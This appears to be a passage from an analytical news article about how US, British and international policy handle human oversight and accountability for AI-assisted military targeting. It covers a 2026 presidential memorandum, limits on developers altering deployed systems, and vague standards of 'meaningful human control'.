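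In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, but he didn't tell the Pentagon to extend the directive to planning or target-ranking software. The memorandum does make commanders accountable for how their forces use AI, but that passage concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, not the choice of targets.

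Another passage weakens developers as a possible source of objection. The White House wants to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. The reason is obvious, since a supplier shouldn't be able to shut down a headquarters' AI system in the middle of a battle. But the restriction also limits what a developer can do after discovering that its model is mislabelling buildings, unless the government agrees to the fix.

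The memorandum calls for rigorous oversight without saying who would carry it out. In a 2026 Small Wars Journal article, Lushenko says that "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" are open to interpretation, and that the argument for building checks into a weapon's design complicates matters further. If officials accept that argument, a system like Annett and Giordano's could count as being under human judgment even though nobody chose the individual target.

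A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. The colonel will therefore answer for the strike, but the statement doesn't specify how many nominations she may approve in an hour or whom she can ask about them.

Other governments use similarly broad terms. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that also covers decision-support systems, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and resist automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and each army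 decides how much training is enough.
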